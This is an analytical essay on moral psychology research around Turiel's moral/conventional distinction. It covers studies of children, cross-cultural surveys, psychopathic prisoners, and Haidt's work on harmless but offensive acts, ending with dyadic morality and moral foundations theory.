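Hare required moral rules to be universalisable, which was a requirement about their wording. For the moral/conventional task, Turiel turned it into the question of whether an act would also be wrong in other places or times, such as another school or the past. He also took from Alan Gewirth the idea that people cannot escape a moral obligation by pointing to their own wishes or to an institution's practices, and turned it into the question of whether the act would still be wrong if it were permitted.

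An interviewer tells the child a short story. In one story, a child who wants a swing pushes another child off it. In another, a child comes to school in pyjamas. The interviewer then asks questions like those below, varying the wording to suit the child's age and culture.

| Question | Typical answer about the swing | Typical answer about the pyjamas |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong to do that? | Yes | Yes |
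| What if the teacher said there was no rule against it? Would it be all right then? | No | Yes |
| Would it be all right in another school or another country? | No | Yes |
| Would it be all right at some other time? | No | Yes |
| Why is it wrong? | The other child got hurt | It isn't allowed; people don't dress like that at school |

Researchers use a child's answers about permission, place and time, called *criterion judgments*, to classify the child's judgment of an act. The judgment counts as moral if the child says the act is wrong, would still be wrong with permission, and would be wrong elsewhere and at other times. It counts as conventional if the child says the act is wrong but would be all right with permission and might be fine elsewhere. If the child sees nothing wrong with the act, the judgment counts as neither.

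The reasons children give fall into *justification categories*. Turiel expected people to justify moral judgments by appealing to harm, justice or rights, and conventional ones by appealing to custom, authority, punishment or the need to coordinate. Some researchers also ask how serious the act is or whether someone should punish it. Judith Smetana, one of Turiel's main collaborators, does not count either as a criterion for distinguishing moral rules from conventions, because people can also take a breach of convention seriously and punish it.

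Two criterion questions with two answers each allow four combinations, but the scoring rule covers only two. A child could say that an act would be wrong here even with permission but fine in another country, or that it would be fine here with permission but wrong in another country without it. The scheme works well only if such mixed answers are rare.

### What the children said

Nucci and Turiel (1978) and Smetana (1981) studied preschool children. Nucci and Turiel counted an event as moral if it concerned the justice, welfare or rights of a person or group. Smetana asked the children whether acts such as throwing water at another child or not saying grace before a snack would be all right if there were no rule about them (examples quoted in Quintelier and Fessler, 2015, *Confounds in moral/conventional studies*). In both studies the children distinguished moral from conventional transgressions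 as Turiel had predicted.

Over the next decade, researchers repeated the task many times with other clear examples of moral violations, such as stealing and destroying someone's property, and of conventional ones, such as chewing gum in class or calling the teacher by her first name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children respond differently to the two kinds by their fourth birthday, and often earlier. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, count more than 60 papers in this tradition. Researchers have found the same pattern among preschoolers in Hong Kong, children in Korea, Ijo children in Nigeria, and children, teenagers and adults in the Virgin Islands. They have also found it among autistic children and maltreated children. The wording and order of the questions seem to make little difference.

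Yau and Smetana's (2003) Hong Kong study also included a third kind of event, the *personal*. Researchers in Turiel's tradition use this term for matters that people regard as their own business, such as whom to choose as a friend. A child who thinks a choice is nobody else's business doesn't think it is wrong, so the criterion questions don't apply. Including this category keeps researchers from treating everything that isn't moral as conventional.

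These results are strong evidence against Kohlberg's view. If four-year-olds thought an act was wrong only because people get punished for it, they would have no reason to say that permission makes it acceptable to wear pyjamas but not to push someone.

Children might, however, be responding to how bad an act is rather than what kind of wrong it is. Pushing someone off a swing is worse than wearing pyjamas, and a child may reason that permission can excuse only small offences. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported in a 2002 conference paper that when they matched the two kinds of transgression for seriousness, children no longer distinguished them by whether they would be wrong without a rule. The children even tended to think the conventional behaviour more obligatory. A single conference paper is weak evidence against dozens of studies, but most of those studies did not match the transgressions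 for seriousness.

### Does the task pick out moral judgments?

Even if children respond differently to the two kinds of act, we still need a reason to call one response a moral judgment. Turiel did not try to settle the philosophers' dispute over his criteria, and Smetana wrote that researchers ask about dimensions "hypothesized to differentiate moral and conventional rules".

Defenders of the task can reply that they don't need a prior definition, since scientists often begin without one. People could point to clear samples of gold long before anyone knew what gold was. Chemists later found a property that those samples shared and other yellow metals lacked, and used it to decide doubtful cases. Hilary Putnam argued that this is how science discovers the nature of a *natural kind*, a category that exists in the world whether or not we have defined it well. Perhaps moral judgment is a psychological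 natural kind. If so, psychologists could begin with judgments that nearly everyone would call moral, such as a child's judgment about hitting, discover which features they share, and use those features to classify disputed cases.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) sketched this defence in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, then attacked the evidence for it. The philosopher Victor Kumar later developed the defence in detail. It requires the features to form what philosophers of science call a *nomological cluster*, meaning that they occur together because of something like a law and not by coincidence. People who think that permission wouldn't excuse an act should also, as a rule, think it wrong elsewhere and at other times. Clear cases of moral judgment should have all of these features.

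Some findings break the pattern. Nucci and Turiel reported in 1993 that Orthodox Jewish children thought that no authority could permit the breach of certain religious rules, but did not think that the rules applied to everyone. Shaun Nichols found in 2002 that American college students gave the same mixed answers about a disgusting breach of table manners. Kumar replies that the clustering needn't be exceptionless. That seems fair, since biologists don't give up the category of birds because penguins can't fly. In both of these studies, too, the acts were not ones that everybody would call moral wrongs to begin with. (Whether a person must see harm in an act to judge it morally wrong is a separate dispute.)

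Mixed or conventional answers about obvious harm would be more damaging. Kelly and colleagues could not find a study that had looked for them properly. Researchers had used hair-pulling and pushing as examples because they were interviewing children, then kept these examples for adults, including psychopathic murderers.

### Whipping, slavery and spanking

Kelly and colleagues surveyed 1,635 adults online, most of them in the United States. Each participant read one pair of stories. After each story, they said whether the act was OK and rated it from 0 (not at all bad) to 9 (very bad).

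In one pair of scenarios, an officer on a cargo ship finds a sailor drunk on watch and whips him five times. One version is set 300 years ago, when whipping was common, legal and widely approved of, and the other is set in 2004. About 10% of participants thought the modern whipping was OK, compared with about 50% for the old one. The difference was much smaller for a pair about slavery, which 11% accepted in the version set in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the version set in the American South.

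Six other pairs varied whether the act was allowed. For example, a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. In one version the law and her principal forbid spanking, and in the other they allow it.

| Harmful act | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse of commandos in a mock interrogation | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
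| A teacher spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping a sailor | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Hair-pulling | 14% | 4% |

The same people answered both questions, so we can work out the minimum share who changed their answer. Only 5% accepted the spanking when it was forbidden, so at most 5% accepted it in both versions. At least 39% must therefore have condemned it when it was forbidden and accepted it when it was allowed. For the whipping 300 years ago, the same reasoning gives at least 40%.

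Kelly and colleagues conclude that harmful transgressions do not reliably produce the moral pattern. Some of their cases strongly support this, but the table also shows that the effect varies greatly between examples. Permission raised acceptance of hair-pulling, which earlier researchers had often used, by only ten points, and 86% still rejected it. Nearly nine in ten rejected slavery even when the story was set in the ancient world. In most of the pairs, the answers also depended on which story people read first, and Kelly and colleagues say they don't know how to interpret this.

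Another pair of scenarios tested Nichols's idea that strong feelings lead people to treat a rule as general. They described people eating parts of their dead relatives at a funeral. The practice was accepted by 74% of participants when it took place in a foreign culture and by 56% when it took place in Northern California. If most participants found the scene upsetting, their feelings did not make them judge the practice the same way in both places.

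### Did participants object to the harm?

In 2009 Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza objected that many participants probably thought the harm in these stories was justified. Someone who approves of harsh training for commandos may condemn the sergeant only because he disobeys an order. Removing the order removes their objection, but it doesn't change their view of the harm, which they never thought was morally wrong.

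Stich, Fessler and Kelly, in *On the Morality of Harm*, accept part of this. They deliberately chose acts that people might condemn for reasons unrelated to the harm. They wanted to refute the claim that any act people consider both a transgression and harmful will produce the moral pattern, whatever their reason for condemning it. Their results refute that claim, but few people would be surprised that it is false, and a defender of Turiel could give it up without much loss.

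Sousa and his colleagues proposed the narrower hypothesis that people who condemn a harmful act as an injustice or a violation of rights will think it is wrong regardless of permission, place and time. Stich and colleagues reply that this is either false or close to trivial, depending on which rights are meant. They consider it false if it includes local rights, such as the right to drive at a certain age. A 15-year-old could hold a driving licence in New Zealand but not in India, and the New Zealand parliament could have changed this. If the hypothesis covers only rights that many people consider universal and inalienable, it seems to predict only that people will be consistent, because someone who believes that an act violates such a right but says that a teacher could permit it has contradicted themselves.

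I think this reply is good but goes a little too far. Which acts people regard as violations of universal rights is an empirical question, and it would be worth knowing that nearly everyone includes unprovoked hitting. But if the narrower hypothesis is right, the task detects beliefs about universal rights, and harm matters only because it often leads people to think someone's rights have been violated.

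Sousa and his colleagues also repeated part of the survey, with samples about a fifth or a sixth of the size. They measured the share of people who condemned an act in one version and accepted it in the other. This share was the same as in the original survey for the commandos, but it was lower for whipping in the past (16%, compared with 41%) and for whipping with permission (3%, compared with 17.5%). Small samples might explain the differences, as Stich and colleagues suggest, but it is still unclear how common the change of mind is.

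### Two complaints about confounds

In 2012 the philosopher Ben Fraser argued that the stories in each pair differed in more than time or permission. Three hundred years ago, whipping may have been the only punishment harsh enough to stop sailors from drinking on watch, and everyone on board depended on the watch, whereas a modern ship has other ways to stop them. A participant might therefore reach different verdicts by applying the same principle to both cases, that harm is permissible if it is necessary for a sufficiently important end. This principle could also explain the effect of permission if people assume that military authorities know which kinds of training are necessary.

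Quintelier and Fessler answer with an experiment they published with Delphine De Smet in 2012. It used two versions of a story set in 2010 on a ship with an American crew, sailing in international waters under a foreign flag. The law of the flag state allows officers to punish sailors by whipping them or withholding food. In one version, whipping is the customary punishment on board and everyone there thinks it appropriate, while nobody approves of withholding food. In the other, the customs are reversed. In both, an officer whips a drunken sailor. Participants were more likely to accept the whipping when it was customary, although it hurt the sailor just as much in both versions.

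This rules out Fraser's explanation, since whipping is no more necessary on one ship than on the other. Participants might still think that sailors who join a ship where everyone approves of whipping have in some sense consented to it, which can change whether it is wrong. Quintelier and Fessler asked participants for their reasons and report finding no sign of a confound, though people don't always know or mention what influenced them.

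They then make the same complaint about the studies that support Turiel. When an interviewer asks a child to imagine a school with no rule against throwing water, the child probably still imagines a teacher who disapproves and classmates who mind. If the school has no rule about saying grace, hardly anything remains to make skipping it wrong. The question therefore removes nearly all of the convention about grace but only a little of the one about throwing water. In their whipping study, people were more likely to accept the whipping when the story made more of the supporting conventions explicit.

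One could reply that if the children can't easily imagine a school where nobody minds being soaked, they must see throwing water as different from skipping grace. Quintelier and Fessler offer another explanation. Almost every group has conventions against selfish violence, because each member gains if the others refrain from it. Researchers picked their moral examples from this small class of acts. The harm in many other acts depends on local rules. Driving at 70 miles an hour is dangerous and unfair to others on a road where everyone expects 50, but it may be neither if the authorities raise the limit and put up signs.

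The whipping experiment is better evidence than the speeding example on whether people think a rule could make the *same harm* acceptable, because the harm stays the same in the whipping experiment. In the speeding example, a change in the rule can change whether the act is harmful. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to endanger others for convenience can therefore condemn the driver before the limit changes and excuse him afterwards.

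### Seven societies

To address the objection that participants might think the harm was justified, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, wrote seven stories about plain wrongs: a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, injures a friend who had hurt him by accident, cheats a stranger in the market, spreads a false rumour that a rival is a thief, bribes a witness so that an innocent person is punished, or rapes a woman he doesn't know.

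Interviewers read the stories aloud, in the local language, to 237 adults in seven groups of 30 to 49 participants. Five groups lived in small-scale societies: the Tsimane' and the Shuar in South America, Yasawan villagers in Fiji, the Karo Batak in Indonesia and the Sursurunga in Melanesia. One of the other two lived in a Ukrainian village and the other in Californian cities. After checking that the participant had understood a story, the interviewer asked how good or bad the act was on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The interviewer then asked again, supposing that a local authority had said the act was not bad, that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

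Fessler and his colleagues expected the ratings to change for an evolutionary reason. Condemning people takes time and makes enemies. Its benefits, such as gaining a good reputation and deterring would-be offenders, mostly come from condemning what happens nearby. If natural selection shaped moral judgment, distant wrongs should bother people less, though people could still consider them wrong. The researchers call this *moral parochialism*.

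In all seven societies, people condemned the acts less strongly when they happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval also reliably reduced condemnation in four societies, with a weaker tendency in the same direction in the other three. Ratings changed most among the Ukrainian villagers and much less among the Yasawans, with the Californians in between. *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* reports similar results from Los Angeles and Seoul, with about the same amount of parochialism in both cities.

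Participants might have been reporting what people in the past or in other societies would think. Fessler and colleagues cannot rule this out, but consider it unlikely, partly because the effect varied from story to story. I don't find that reason persuasive, because participants may well believe that people long ago tolerated wife-beating but not theft, which would also make the effect vary between stories.

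Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, looked at the same data and drew the opposite conclusion. They counted how often people who had called an act bad or extremely bad then called it neutral or good. Depending on the society and the question, between 77% and 98% of answers did not change in this way. Even if a move from "extremely bad" to "bad" counts as a change, between 56% and 83% of answers showed no softening. They question whether a pattern that appears in only a minority of answers can be an evolved feature of human moral judgment.

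Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016), in *Moral parochialism misunderstood*, respond that the theory predicts only that condemnation will tend to weaken, not that people will switch from condemning an act to accepting it. They also reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad", as their critics preferred, and still found the effect in six of the seven societies. They report that the share of participants who became milder was more than four times the share who became harsher when an authority approved of the act, more than nine times when it happened long ago, and more than eleven times when it happened far away. If people had changed their answers at random, the two shares would have been equal.

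Piazza and Sousa's own figures are less lopsided. Among answers that still condemned the act, 16% had become milder and 10% harsher. If we include answers that changed to neutral or good, about a quarter of all answers became milder and under a tenth became harsher. One side counts answers and the other counts participants, but on either count distance makes people milder more often than harsher.

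The disagreement is mostly about what the moral pattern requires. Turiel asks *whether* the act would still be wrong. The results from the seven societies support him on that question, since people nearly always said that rape, theft and the other acts were still bad. Fessler and colleagues asked *how* wrong it would be, and found that distance and permission make some difference. A person can consistently think that robbery is wrong everywhere and be less troubled by a robbery in ancient Rome than by one next door.

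All seven stories in their study are about harm or injustice, so it also lacks the comparison with conventions that the natural kind defence most needs. A participant who lowers theft from "extremely bad" to "bad" when it happens far away or long ago might say that eating with the wrong hand becomes perfectly fine. Distance would then affect judgements about both kinds of rule, but it would affect those about conventions much more. The survey about whipping and spanking also lacks this comparison.

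So the evidence supports a weaker claim than the defence's original one. For some acts, mostly unprovoked and selfish harms, people across many societies give all the answers that Turiel called moral. For other harms, especially punishments and training, the answers depend on rules and custom. Nobody has drawn a representative sample of the acts people condemn, so we don't know which group is larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists blasphemy, marrying a cousin and speaking ill of the dead among the serious transgressions that researchers have mostly not asked people about in this way.

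A tendency may be enough to support Kumar's view that moral judgment is a natural kind, but it doesn't make the task a reliable test of individual judgments. Under the scoring rule, someone who says that whipping was acceptable in 1700 but is wrong now isn't making a moral judgment about the modern officer. It is at least as reasonable to say that they are, and that the rule misclassifies their judgment.

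### Can psychopaths tell the difference?

Researchers have used the task to decide whether some people can make moral judgments at all. Psychopaths, whom clinicians diagnose with a checklist, are an obvious group to study because they typically reason normally and know what society forbids, but often harm others and show no guilt.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of the task to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic prisoners, all of whom faced charges of murder or manslaughter. The non-psychopathic prisoners distinguished moral from conventional transgressions much as other adults do, but the psychopathic prisoners did not. In 1997 Blair reported similar results when he compared children with psychopathic tendencies to children with other emotional and behavioural difficulties.

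Philosophers drew large conclusions from this result. Neil Levy argued that we should excuse psychopaths from moral responsibility because they see every offence as merely conventional, so that to them robbing someone is no worse than double-parking. Others used the result to defend *internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is to some extent motivated to do it. Psychopaths seem to be counterexamples, since they call acts wrong and do them without a qualm. But if they can't distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, perhaps they don't really make moral judgments, and so aren't counterexamples.

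The result supports Levy less than it may appear to. Someone who fails to distinguish the two kinds of act could say that permission would excuse both or that it would excuse neither. Blair's psychopathic prisoners tended to say neither, so they treated breaches of convention as if they were moral wrongs. A prisoner who hopes to seem reformed has good reason to say that both kinds of act are wrong even when permitted. Even if Levy is right about what psychopaths understand, his conclusion needs further argument, because we already blame and punish people who break conventional rules, as Manuel Vargas and Nichols point out.

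Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) studied a larger group of 109 prisoners. They asked only about authority independence and made participants choose between fixed answers, which left less room to try to make a good impression. They measured psychopathy with the revised checklist and two other instruments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their performance on the task. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that the data are insufficient to show that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

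Aharoni and colleagues changed the task, so their results do not strictly contradict Blair's. But their study deserves more weight because it had more than five times as many participants and a better safeguard against strategic answers. Kumar takes the middle position that psychopaths have an incomplete grasp of moral concepts and make what he calls "proto moral judgments". That was a reasonable reading of Blair's results, but if psychopathy makes no difference to performance on the task, then performance on it is no evidence that their grasp is incomplete.

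Some prisoners who feel no guilt about hurting people can apparently say that doing so would be wrong even if those in charge allowed it. Internalists can still deny that this answer expresses a moral judgment, but they can no longer cite the moral/conventional task as evidence for that.

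## Must people see harm before they judge a wrong to be moral?

In most studies that use the moral/conventional task, the acts that participants judge to be moral wrongs also hurt somebody. Turiel didn't think this was a coincidence, because he held that the moral domain consists of matters of welfare, justice and rights. He offered this as a claim about how people think, which evidence could overturn. In 1981 he and the anthropologist Richard Shweder, later one of his main critics, wrote that the meaning of "morality" is "something discovered, not stipulated".

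The studies of whipping and spanking tested whether harm is enough to make people treat an act as a moral wrong, not whether it is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel's account predicts that people will not give the moral pattern of answers about an act if they see no harm, injustice or violation of rights in it.

### Haircuts, chicken and fish

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller's study in Bhubaneswar and Hyde Park looked like a clear counterexample. The widow's fish was one of 39 cases they presented to participants, who included children as young as five and, in Bhubaneswar, both Brahman and "Untouchable" families. In another, a man kicks a dog sleeping on the road. In a third, an eldest son gets a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death.

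Both communities treated kicking the dog as a moral wrong. Only the Indians objected to what the son and the widow did, and they answered the follow-up questions about those two cases much as they had about the dog. Shweder and his colleagues found hardly any norms that people in Bhubaneswar treated as conventions. They concluded that people there regard the social order as a moral order, which nobody can alter by agreement.

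Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the Indians did see harm in these acts. Shweder himself had reported that people in Bhubaneswar believed the father's soul would not receive salvation if the son ate chicken. They also believed that fish is a "hot" food that stimulates sexual appetite, so a widow who eats it may have sex, which would offend her husband's spirit and lead to great suffering. On this view, both communities think it is wrong to cause harm but disagree about which acts cause it.

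They also objected to Shweder's method. He had found few conventions even among the Americans, although Turiel regularly found many in his interviews. Perhaps Shweder's questions would have missed conventional thinking anywhere.

The reply shows that an American who sees no victim shouldn't assume that people in Bhubaneswar see none either, but not that they condemn the widow *because* they believe she causes suffering. They might condemn her first and find the belief a convenient explanation. The harm to the husband's spirit also seems to presuppose the wrong that Turiel wants it to explain, since he presumably takes offence because his widow owes him a chaste life. The father's lost salvation fits Turiel's reply better, since it would be a misfortune for him even if his son owed him nothing.

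Turiel's own research soon produced a case that did not fit his theory well. In 1991 he, Carolyn Hildebrandt and Cecilia Wainryb published interviews with American high school and college students about abortion, pornography, homosexuality and incest. Many of those who objected to abortion cited harm to the unborn child, as Turiel would expect. But a substantial number of students said that incest was wrong regardless of country, law or custom, and justified this by appealing to religion, biological or psychological normality, or tradition rather than to harm, justice or rights.

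These students gave the moral pattern of answers, but Turiel and his colleagues chose not to call their judgments moral. They thought it more precise to keep the word for judgments like those about killing and rape. Anybody may use a word in this way, but there is a price. If a judgment has to concern harm, justice or rights before it may count as moral, then no interview could ever show that people moralise harmless acts, and the claim that Turiel had offered as a discovery becomes a stipulation. (The students were also less united than this may suggest. In the same study, 53% thought incest should be legal in the United States and 68% thought it should be legal in another country, although one can think that an act is both wrong and none of the law's business.)

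### Asking who was hurt

The obvious way to make progress was to ask participants whether they saw any harm. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, wrote stories about acts that they expected people to find offensive but harmless:

- A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave every week.
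- A family eats its dog after a car has killed it.
- A brother and sister secretly kiss each other passionately on the mouth.
- A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks it and eats it.

The acts are private because Turiel had pointed out that burning a flag in public upsets other people, so a person who cares only about harm could still object to it.

The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, the prosperous southern Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, and Recife, in Brazil's poor north-east. In each city they questioned 30 adults and 30 children from a higher social class and the same numbers from a lower one. The higher-class adults were university students. The lower-class adults included people approached outside a McDonald's in a poor part of Philadelphia, pupils at a night school in Recife, and maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre.

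After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, and if so, who and how. Participants also said whether it would bother them to see the act and whether someone should stop or punish the person. Finally, they imagined one country where people often do this and another where they never do, and said whether both customs were OK or one of them was "bad or wrong". The table gives the adults' average answers across the five stories. The last column includes only cases in which a participant said that nobody was hurt but that the act would bother them.

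| Adults | Someone was hurt | Stop or punish the person | One country's custom is wrong | Custom is wrong (no harm seen, but bothered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, lower class | 40% | 63% | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, higher class | 41% | 35% | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, lower class | 51% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, higher class | 35% | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, lower class | 34% | 63% | 63% | 60% |
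| Philadelphia, higher class | 28% | 19% | 14% | 10% |

The last column counts most strongly against Turiel's view. In all three cities, lower-class adults who had just said that nobody was hurt usually still said that the custom was wrong. When participants did mention harm, they mostly meant harm to the person acting, such as guilt or an upset stomach. They named another victim in only 13% of cases. The kissing story was the least successful as an example of a harmless act, since a majority thought that the siblings, their parents or someone else might suffer.

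The cities differed, as Haidt and his colleagues had expected, but social class mattered far more. Averaged across the groups in the fourth column, about 66% of lower-class answers and 23% of higher-class answers condemned the foreign custom, while the averages for the three cities ranged only from 39% to 48%. A harm-based morality of the kind Turiel described fits the Philadelphia students well, but it fits people who lived a few streets away from them much less well.

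The class groups in Philadelphia also differed in race and religion. The lower-class adults were all Black and mostly Baptist, while the students were all White and came from several religions. But in Porto Alegre, where everyone was White and nearly everyone was Catholic, the gap was still 35 points. Schooling is a more likely explanation than race or religion, because the students had many more years of education.

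### Should punishment count?

Critics object that Haidt and his colleagues used the wrong questions to decide whether someone was moralising an act. The team relied on the questions about other countries and about stopping or punishing the person, but Turiel's school doesn't count punishment as a criterion, because people also punish breaches of convention.

Haidt's own figures support the objection. In his story about a boy who comes to school without the required uniform, 60% of adults wanted the boy stopped or punished, but only 17% thought a country with a different custom would be doing something wrong. The column about punishment is therefore weak evidence of whether people regard an act as a moral wrong.

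The question about other countries is closer to one of Turiel's, and it shows the class difference just as clearly. But the interviewers never asked whether the act would be all right if an authority allowed it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as its reason for doubting that the study was a fair test. Calling a custom "bad" may also mean less than calling it immoral. Someone might call eating dogs killed on the road a bad custom because the meat could make people ill.

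The researchers' comparison stories raise a further problem. In one, a child pushes another off a swing. The students judged such a custom to be wrong in only 59% of their answers, compared with 86% for the lower-class participants. For a story about a man who eats with his hands, the figures were 4% and 37%. The students seem to have been reluctant to criticise any foreign custom, even one that hurts children. This reluctance probably accounts for some of the class difference in the harmless stories, although that difference was 43 points, larger than for either comparison story.

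### Spitting in a glass

Haidt and colleagues found that, except among the students, people's feelings about an act predicted their moral judgments better than their beliefs about harm did. The philosopher Shaun Nichols has a similar theory. He argues that children learn all sorts of rules from the people around them, and that we treat a rule as more than a convention when it forbids something that would upset us even without the rule. He calls these rules "norms with feeling". Suffering upsets nearly everyone, which would explain why people treated the rules in Turiel's harmful examples as more than conventions. If Nichols is right, people should treat rules against disgusting behaviour similarly, even when nobody suffers.

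In an experiment published in 2002, Nichols told participants about Bill, who spits into his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks it. Participants mostly said that this would not be OK even if the hosts had told everyone that they could spit in their food and drink. They judged the spitting more like one child hitting another than like wearing pyjamas at school, but their explanation was that spitting is disgusting. In a second experiment, participants also filled in a questionnaire about how easily they are disgusted. Those who were more easily disgusted thought Bill's behaviour more serious and were less likely to say that the hosts could make it acceptable.

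Nichols had not asked whether Bill harmed anyone. When Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether Bill's action negatively affected anybody, 71% said it did, because of the other guests. Those who thought so were more likely to say that Bill acted wrongly even with the hosts' permission. The researchers also suspected that thinking about Bill had influenced how participants rated their own sensitivity to disgust, so in another experiment they gave the questionnaire two weeks before the story. This time only participants' ratings of harm, and not their disgust sensitivity, predicted whether they thought the act would be wrong where no norm forbade it or where everyone accepted it.

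These results seriously weaken the evidence that disgust leads people to judge a wrong to be moral even when they see no harm. They support Turiel less than they seem to, because "negatively affected" is a broad definition of harm. The other guests suffer only disgust, so participants who called Bill's act harmful may have meant the same thing as those who called it disgusting.

This reading would also explain why Nichols's participants called the spitting wrong even with the host's permission, but not wrong everywhere. The host's permission doesn't stop people from feeling sick, but nobody would feel sick in a country where everyone is used to spitting at the table.

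### Harms that depend on a custom

The guests' disgust is what Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin call a *contingent harm*, one that exists only because of a norm that people could change. The danger of driving on the left in France is another example. An *intrinsic harm* comes from the act itself and would remain whatever people agreed. A puppy suffers under torture even if the whole community approves.

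Turiel's claim concerns intrinsic harm, so people who take his test must be able to distinguish it from harm that depends on convention. To see that wearing pyjamas to work would be harmless in a society that didn't object to it, they must put aside what they know about their own offices. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, suggested that some people do this more readily than others, and that those who do it less readily will treat too many acts as wrong everywhere.

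Royzman and colleagues measured this tendency with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short arithmetic problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Among American adults recruited online, those with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would not be OK even in a culture where everyone had agreed that it was OK. The researchers concluded that reflection may help to set "the boundaries of the moral domain as such".

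They then applied this to Haidt's results. Other researchers had linked poverty to poorer performance on cognitive tasks, so they suggested that perhaps the lower-class participants in Philadelphia and Brazil had the same values as the students but were worse at imagining a society with other customs.

Royzman and his colleagues found an association between reflection and judgment in one sample, but they did not compare social classes. For this suggestion to explain the class difference, researchers would also have to show, at a minimum, that the classes differ in reflection and that the difference in their judgments shrinks after controlling for reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Royzman and his colleagues could have collected the data to check this but did not.

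The explanation also fits some of Haidt's findings better than others. It could account for the lower-class participants who said that eating with one's hands would be wrong anywhere. It fits less well with those who said that nobody was hurt when the family ate its dog but still condemned the custom, because people who saw no harm can't have mistaken a contingent harm for an intrinsic one. Whether condemning a custom is a mistake also depends on the act. It is hard to see what could be wrong with wearing pyjamas in an office where nobody minds. But someone who believes that incest is wrong in itself can imagine a society that approves of it and think that the society is wrong.

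### Flags in Mongolia, manners in China

Neither side had yet asked the same people about both harm and authority in a form that Turiel's school would accept. Haidt had left out authority, and most of Turiel's followers had left out harm. Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues asked about both in studies published in 2016 and 2020. They presented people in Mongolia with acts like Haidt's, such as eating a pet dog that a car had run over, using the national flag to clean a toilet and defecating in a Buddhist temple. Participants said whether anyone was harmed and then answered questions that closely followed Turiel's. They often gave the moral pattern of answers about acts they had described as harmless.

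These are the best-designed studies testing Turiel's claim abroad, and their results go against it. But they cover only a few acts in one country, and a Buddhist who says that nobody was harmed in the temple may be thinking only of people.

Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) tested a broader range of acts in China. They questioned 566 people at a university in Shenyang, mostly students and 84% women. Each participant read three stories of one type. Five of the types were harm, unfairness, disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. The researchers added breaches of *wenming* (cultured behaviour) and of *xiao* (the reverence that children owe to their parents), which they thought mattered especially in China.

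Participants said whether the act was wrong. They then said whether it would still be wrong if their own society and the people they respected saw nothing wrong with it, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. Berniūnas and his colleagues describe someone who answers yes every time as having a strong *normative conviction*. They avoid calling it a moral judgment because they doubt that Chinese speakers divide moral from conventional norms as English speakers do. (Studies of the Chinese word usually translated as "moral" are part of the reason.)

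The Chinese participants had strong convictions about harmful and unfair acts, and also about uncultured behaviour and a lack of reverence for parents. They also rated each act on several qualities, including how much suffering it caused, how unfair it was and how uncultured it was. These three ratings all helped to predict their convictions, but how uncultured they considered the act was the best predictor overall.

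This result is a problem for the view that people treat bad manners as a matter of local custom. It less clearly refutes the view that people must see harm to judge a wrong to be moral. Uncultured behaviour usually happens in public and bothers other people, and rudeness to elderly parents hurts them. Harm did predict the answers, though less well than lack of culture. The study shows that harm isn't the whole explanation in this group, but unlike Haidt's last column, it doesn't isolate acts that participants considered harmless.

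### One template or several foundations

Psychologists have drawn two general theories from disputes like these. According to Kurt Gray's *theory of dyadic morality*, every moral judgment rests on a single template, a dyad in which one party deliberately harms another who is vulnerable. Turiel treats harm as something a child can see, such as the pain of a blow, whereas Gray counts whatever the person judging perceives as harm. Harm in this sense comes in degrees, and people can perceive it so quickly that they sense a victim before they can say who it is. The suffering of the husband's spirit therefore counts as harm in Gray's theory.

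The dyadic theory predicts that the more harm people perceive in an act, the more immoral they will think it, whether it involves violence, disloyalty or sex. It also predicts that when two groups disagree about whether an act is immoral, they will disagree about how much harm it does. (Nicolas Baumard and others have proposed a theory of the same general shape in which everything comes down to fairness.)

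According to *moral foundations theory*, which Haidt developed with several colleagues, morality instead has several separate sources. The theory grew out of Shweder's later work, which distinguished three ways of thinking about morality. An *ethics of autonomy* deals with harm, rights and justice, an *ethics of community* with duty, respect and one's role in the group, and an *ethics of divinity* with keeping oneself pure and avoiding what degrades the soul. Wu, Ma-Kellams and colleagues (2025) recount in *Culture and morality* that Haidt divided these three into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to the theory, everyone can draw on all five, but cultures, and political groups within a country, weight them differently. On his website, Haidt compares such groups to distinct cultures and connects the idea with his early finding that classes differed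 more than countries.

This theory predicts that some people will judge an act immoral because it is impure or disloyal, without perceiving harm in it. It also predicts that groups can agree about who was hurt and still disagree about what is wrong.

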